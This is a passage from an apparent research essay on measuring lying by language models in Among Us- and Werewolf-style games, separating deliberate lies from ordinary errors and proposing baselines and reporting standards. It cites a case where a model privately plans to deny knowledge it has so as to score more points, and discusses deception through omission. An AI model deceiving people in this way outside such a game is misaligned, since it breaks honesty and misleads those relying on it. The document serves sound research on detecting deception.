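The best available figures come from Yuan and colleagues' 270 games, which resemble Among Us rather than Werewolf. In these games, 15.1% of the crew's checkable claims about locations and sightings were false, compared with 22.1% of the impostors'. If the crew's false claims were all errors and impostors made errors at the same rate, errors would account for about 68% of the impostors' false claims. If impostors made errors half as often as the crew, the share would be about 34%.

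But these rates have different denominators. The crew's rate covers only location and sighting claims and counts both "false" and "wrong room" verdicts, while the impostors' rate covers every type of checkable claim and counts only "false" verdicts. The 68% is therefore not a proper estimate.

Yuan and colleagues also report a truthfulness score, defined for both sides as the percentage of checkable claims that the program marked true. The crew scored 76.8% and the impostors 62.6%. Dividing the crew's remaining 23.2% by the impostors' 37.4% gives a share of 62%.

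This comparison has a different problem, which is that the impostor's true and false rates sometimes add up to far less than 100%. They should come close to 100%, since other verdicts on checkable claims seem to be rare, and in some settings they do. When Claude Opus 4.7 played every seat, however, the rates were 38.8% true and 11.2% false, or only 50% in total. The published rates are averages over games, so the most likely explanation is that games in which the impostor made no checkable claim were averaged in as 0% true and 0% false. If so, the 37.4% includes many claims that nobody made.

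In three of the nine settings, the impostors' true and false claims add up to at least 99%, so empty games can't have affected these figures much. On average, 18.0% of the crew's claims and 24.2% of the impostors' claims in these settings were not true, which gives a share of 74%. This comparison is still imperfect, because the crew and the impostor ran on different models in all three settings. A model's own error rate as a crewmate would be a better baseline for its claims as an impostor.

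| Rates compared | Crew | Impostors | Share of errors if both sides err equally (rough 95% interval) | Share if impostors err half as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates of false claims, with different denominators | 15.1% | 22.1% | 68% (59–79%) | 34% |
| Claims not marked true, all nine settings | 23.2% | 37.4% | 62% (53–72%) | 31% |
| Claims not marked true, three settings | 18.0% | 24.2% | 74% (63–88%) | 37% |

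If both sides are instead equally error-prone in their sincere claims, the three shares in the fourth column fall to 63%, 51% and 69%.

The intervals are calculated from those that Yuan and colleagues publish for each rate. They resampled the 30 random seeds 20,000 times and kept all games from one seed together, which allows for correlation between statements from the same game. Treating every claim as independent would make the intervals too narrow. With $m$ claims per game and a correlation of $\rho$ between claims from the same game, the variance is larger by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. For example, with ten claims per game and a correlation of 0.1, the interval would be 38% wider.

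Combining the published intervals still treats the crew's and impostors' rates as independent, although the two sides play in the same games and respond to each other. Resampling the seeds and recalculating the share each time would be better, and the released logs should allow it. Li and colleagues already do something similar by resampling whole Werewolf games, as do Cui and colleagues in their study of how werewolves talk.

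The assumed error rate for impostors creates more uncertainty than chance does. Halving it halves every estimate. The estimates also depend on which model extracts the claims. In the 30 games with GPT-5.5 in every seat, the published rates give a share of 60% when GPT-5.5 extracts the claims and 71% when Claude Opus 4.7 does. The QUACK figures suggest that errors could plausibly account for a third to three quarters of the impostors' false claims. These figures come from one map with one impostor per game, and nobody knows whether the range would be similar in Werewolf.

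### Crude lies or ordinary errors

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the impostors' lies are crude. They give each model a sophistication score, which is the share of its false claims as impostor that are near misses rather than outright falsehoods. The average score was 1.3%, a pattern they call "deception collapse".

Errors would also look crude, because a player that misremembers a room usually names one it was never in. The score is also low partly because the program can count only a claim about a whole period as a near miss, which excludes a false sighting, however cleverly the impostor chose it.

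The examples in the paper have the same difficulty. Yuan and colleagues label the crewmate's false sighting of Diana as a hallucination and the impostor's false sighting of Eve as deception collapse, although the mistake is the same. The impostor's claim may well be a lie, but its crudeness is not evidence that it is one.

The logs could help separate the two explanations. The simplest test is to calculate the sophistication score for the crew. If about 1% of the crew's false claims are near misses too, the impostors' low score is not evidence of how well they lie.

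A better test would use the time and place of each kill. An impostor has more reason to lie about where it was during the kill than before it. As an invented example, suppose the crew gets 12% of claims about earlier movements wrong and 16% of claims about the time of the kill, while impostors get 13% and 40% wrong. If the impostors' errors increased as much as the crew's, about 17% of their claims about the time of the kill would be wrong. The other 23 percentage points would be hard to explain as ordinary forgetting. Researchers could also check whether those false claims usually place the impostor farther from the body, which would suggest lying rather than random error.

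Researchers can't determine from the logs what an impostor intended. Players had to reply in meetings with only the words their character would say, so the speeches come with no private reasoning. But the games can be replayed, so a researcher should be able to reconstruct what the impostor had seen and run a belief check on where the impostor was.

### Do werewolves err as often as villagers?

Werewolves know who their partners are and whom they attacked, so they should make fewer mistakes about those facts. Accusations therefore don't belong in the baseline, because a villager who wrongly calls someone a werewolf has usually guessed, while a werewolf who does so knows the truth. In the QUACK games, fewer than half of all accusations named the impostor. A study that counts such guesses as errors will greatly overestimate how many of the werewolves' false accusations are mistakes. The definition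 of truthfulness used by Yuan and colleagues doesn't specify whether accusations count, which is another reason to recalculate the shares from the logs.

On the other hand, a werewolf must track two histories, the real one and its cover story. The impostor's prompt in QUACK includes advice to move through rooms to build a plausible route and to pretend to do tasks. A model that later confuses its real route with the one it meant to describe will make errors that a crewmate would not. GPT-3.5's many obvious errors as a werewolf are weak evidence of this, because most were probably accidental disclosures, which are true and so don't count here.

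In the three QUACK settings with the most complete figures, the impostors' rate of false claims was 1.34 times the crew's. If impostors made errors only about a third more often than the crew, errors could explain all of their false claims. That explanation is unlikely, since the prompt told impostors to claim that they were doing tasks, but the two rates alone don't rule it out.

Researchers can estimate $k$ by running matched games with and without a supplied record. In the invented example, the record removed 75 of the honest players' false statements and 50 of the werewolves'. If it removed the same proportion of each side's errors and didn't affect lies, werewolves made errors about two thirds as often as honest players. The estimated share of counted lies that are errors then falls from 75% to 50%.

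Another way to estimate how many counted lies are errors is to change a player's role at a saved point in the game and see how its false claims change. This needs many repetitions because models' responses vary even when nothing has changed. When Li and colleagues replayed unaltered game days, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the original game.

The two sides also talk about different things. Suppose that honest players are wrong in 4% of their claims about deaths and 16% of their claims about votes, and make equal numbers of each. Their overall error rate is 10%. If three quarters of the werewolves' claims are about votes, the right baseline for them is 13%. Researchers should calculate $e$ separately for each kind of claim, then weight each result by that kind's share of the werewolves' claims.

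The rate of false claims also depends on the information players receive. When Yuan and colleagues removed the images and left GPT-5.5 with only text, the crew's rate of false location and sighting claims rose from 12.4% to 17.4%. A baseline borrowed from another study, or even from another version of the same game, could therefore be badly wrong.

Players on the honest side sometimes lie, which makes the baseline too high. Seers and witches often pretend to be villagers, so the baseline should leave out claims about the speaker's own role and, if there are enough data, use only ordinary villagers. Even villagers may lie to avoid being voted out. If a quarter of the honest side's false statements are lies, an estimate of 74% falls to 56%. Self-reports are a poor way to find these lies, since villagers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues called most of their own statements deceptive.

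### Lies that look like errors, and deception that isn't false

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real lies as hallucinations. Du and Zhang may have done so with the werewolf's false remark about two silent players, since the remark helped the werewolf's side. Xu and colleagues tend to count such statements as lies, because their rule is that camouflage produced after private reasoning can't be a hallucination. Two teams that classify false statements so differently could get very different error rates from the same transcript.

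A player can also pretend not to know something. *Four Bridges* (2026) gives examples from a different game, in which a player may privately learn which location is the "death room". In one run, Claude Fable 5 tells the others, "I don't have the info." In its private reasoning, it says it is denying knowledge so that the players will split up and it can score more points. The message alone looks like honest ignorance. A werewolf could likewise say it has forgotten how it voted, and a researcher looking for memory problems might believe it.

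Much deception makes no claim that can be checked. In the Among Us games of Milkowski and Weninger, most utterances by both sides were suggestions and instructions, and impostors made only slightly more assertions than the crew. A false-statement rate therefore covers only a small part of what the players said. In QUACK, the impostor's prompt includes advice to mix real information with "strategically omitted details". An impostor that follows this advice well will have a lower rate of false claims than one that lies clumsily.

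*Lies We Can See* reports a different mix of deception. In 192 games of a Minecraft version of Among Us, an automatic judge counted 11,183 deceptive acts by impostors. About 60% were physical, such as pretending to do a task or stalking a victim. Of the spoken acts, 92% involved asserting something false, whereas Milkowski and Weninger found mostly vague or hedged talk. The two studies used different models and labels, and both probably affect how much deception a count of falsehoods misses. The judge labelled only impostors, so the study provides no baseline for errors, and its authors warn that some acts counted as deception may just be good play. Werewolf has fewer physical acts, but a werewolf can still mislead the village by voting against its partner.

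The estimated share of errors applies only to false statements. Even if 70% of a werewolf's false statements are errors, it may still deceive the village constantly in ways that don't involve false statements.

### What to report

A study that counts lies in Werewolf should report:

- the number of checkable claims and the false-statement rate for each side, by role and kind of claim, with intervals that resample whole games;
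- how it handled invalid answers, accidental disclosures and claims it couldn't check;
- the checker's measured accuracy on each side, and the rates before and after correction;
- the estimated share of errors for several values of $k$ and $h$, including cases where werewolves err less often and more often than honest players;
- the results of belief checks on a random sample of false statements from both sides, including how many remained undetermined;
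- deception by omission or true statements, counted separately from lies.

The total should include the undetermined cases. Suppose a researcher examines 60 of the werewolves' 120 false statements in the invented games and finds 27 lies, 21 errors and 12 undetermined cases. Errors then make up between 35% and 55% of the sample, depending on how many of the undetermined cases were errors. With 60 statements, sampling error widens this range to roughly 24% to 67%. The wider range doesn't account for statements from the same game being related.

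Reporting the count under each labelling rule would also show how much the headline number depends on the rule. The next table gives these counts for the same invented games. On the honest side, the researcher examined 60 of the 90 false statements and found 4 lies and 6 undetermined cases. The last row scales both samples up to all the false statements.

| Rule for counting a lie | Werewolf side, of 1,000 statements | Honest side, of 1,000 statements |
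|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a werewolf | 1,000 | 0 |
| The speaker calls the statement deceptive | 600 | 450 |
| The game record contradicts the statement | 120 | 90 |
| The record contradicts it, and further checks indicate a lie | 54–78 | 6–15 |
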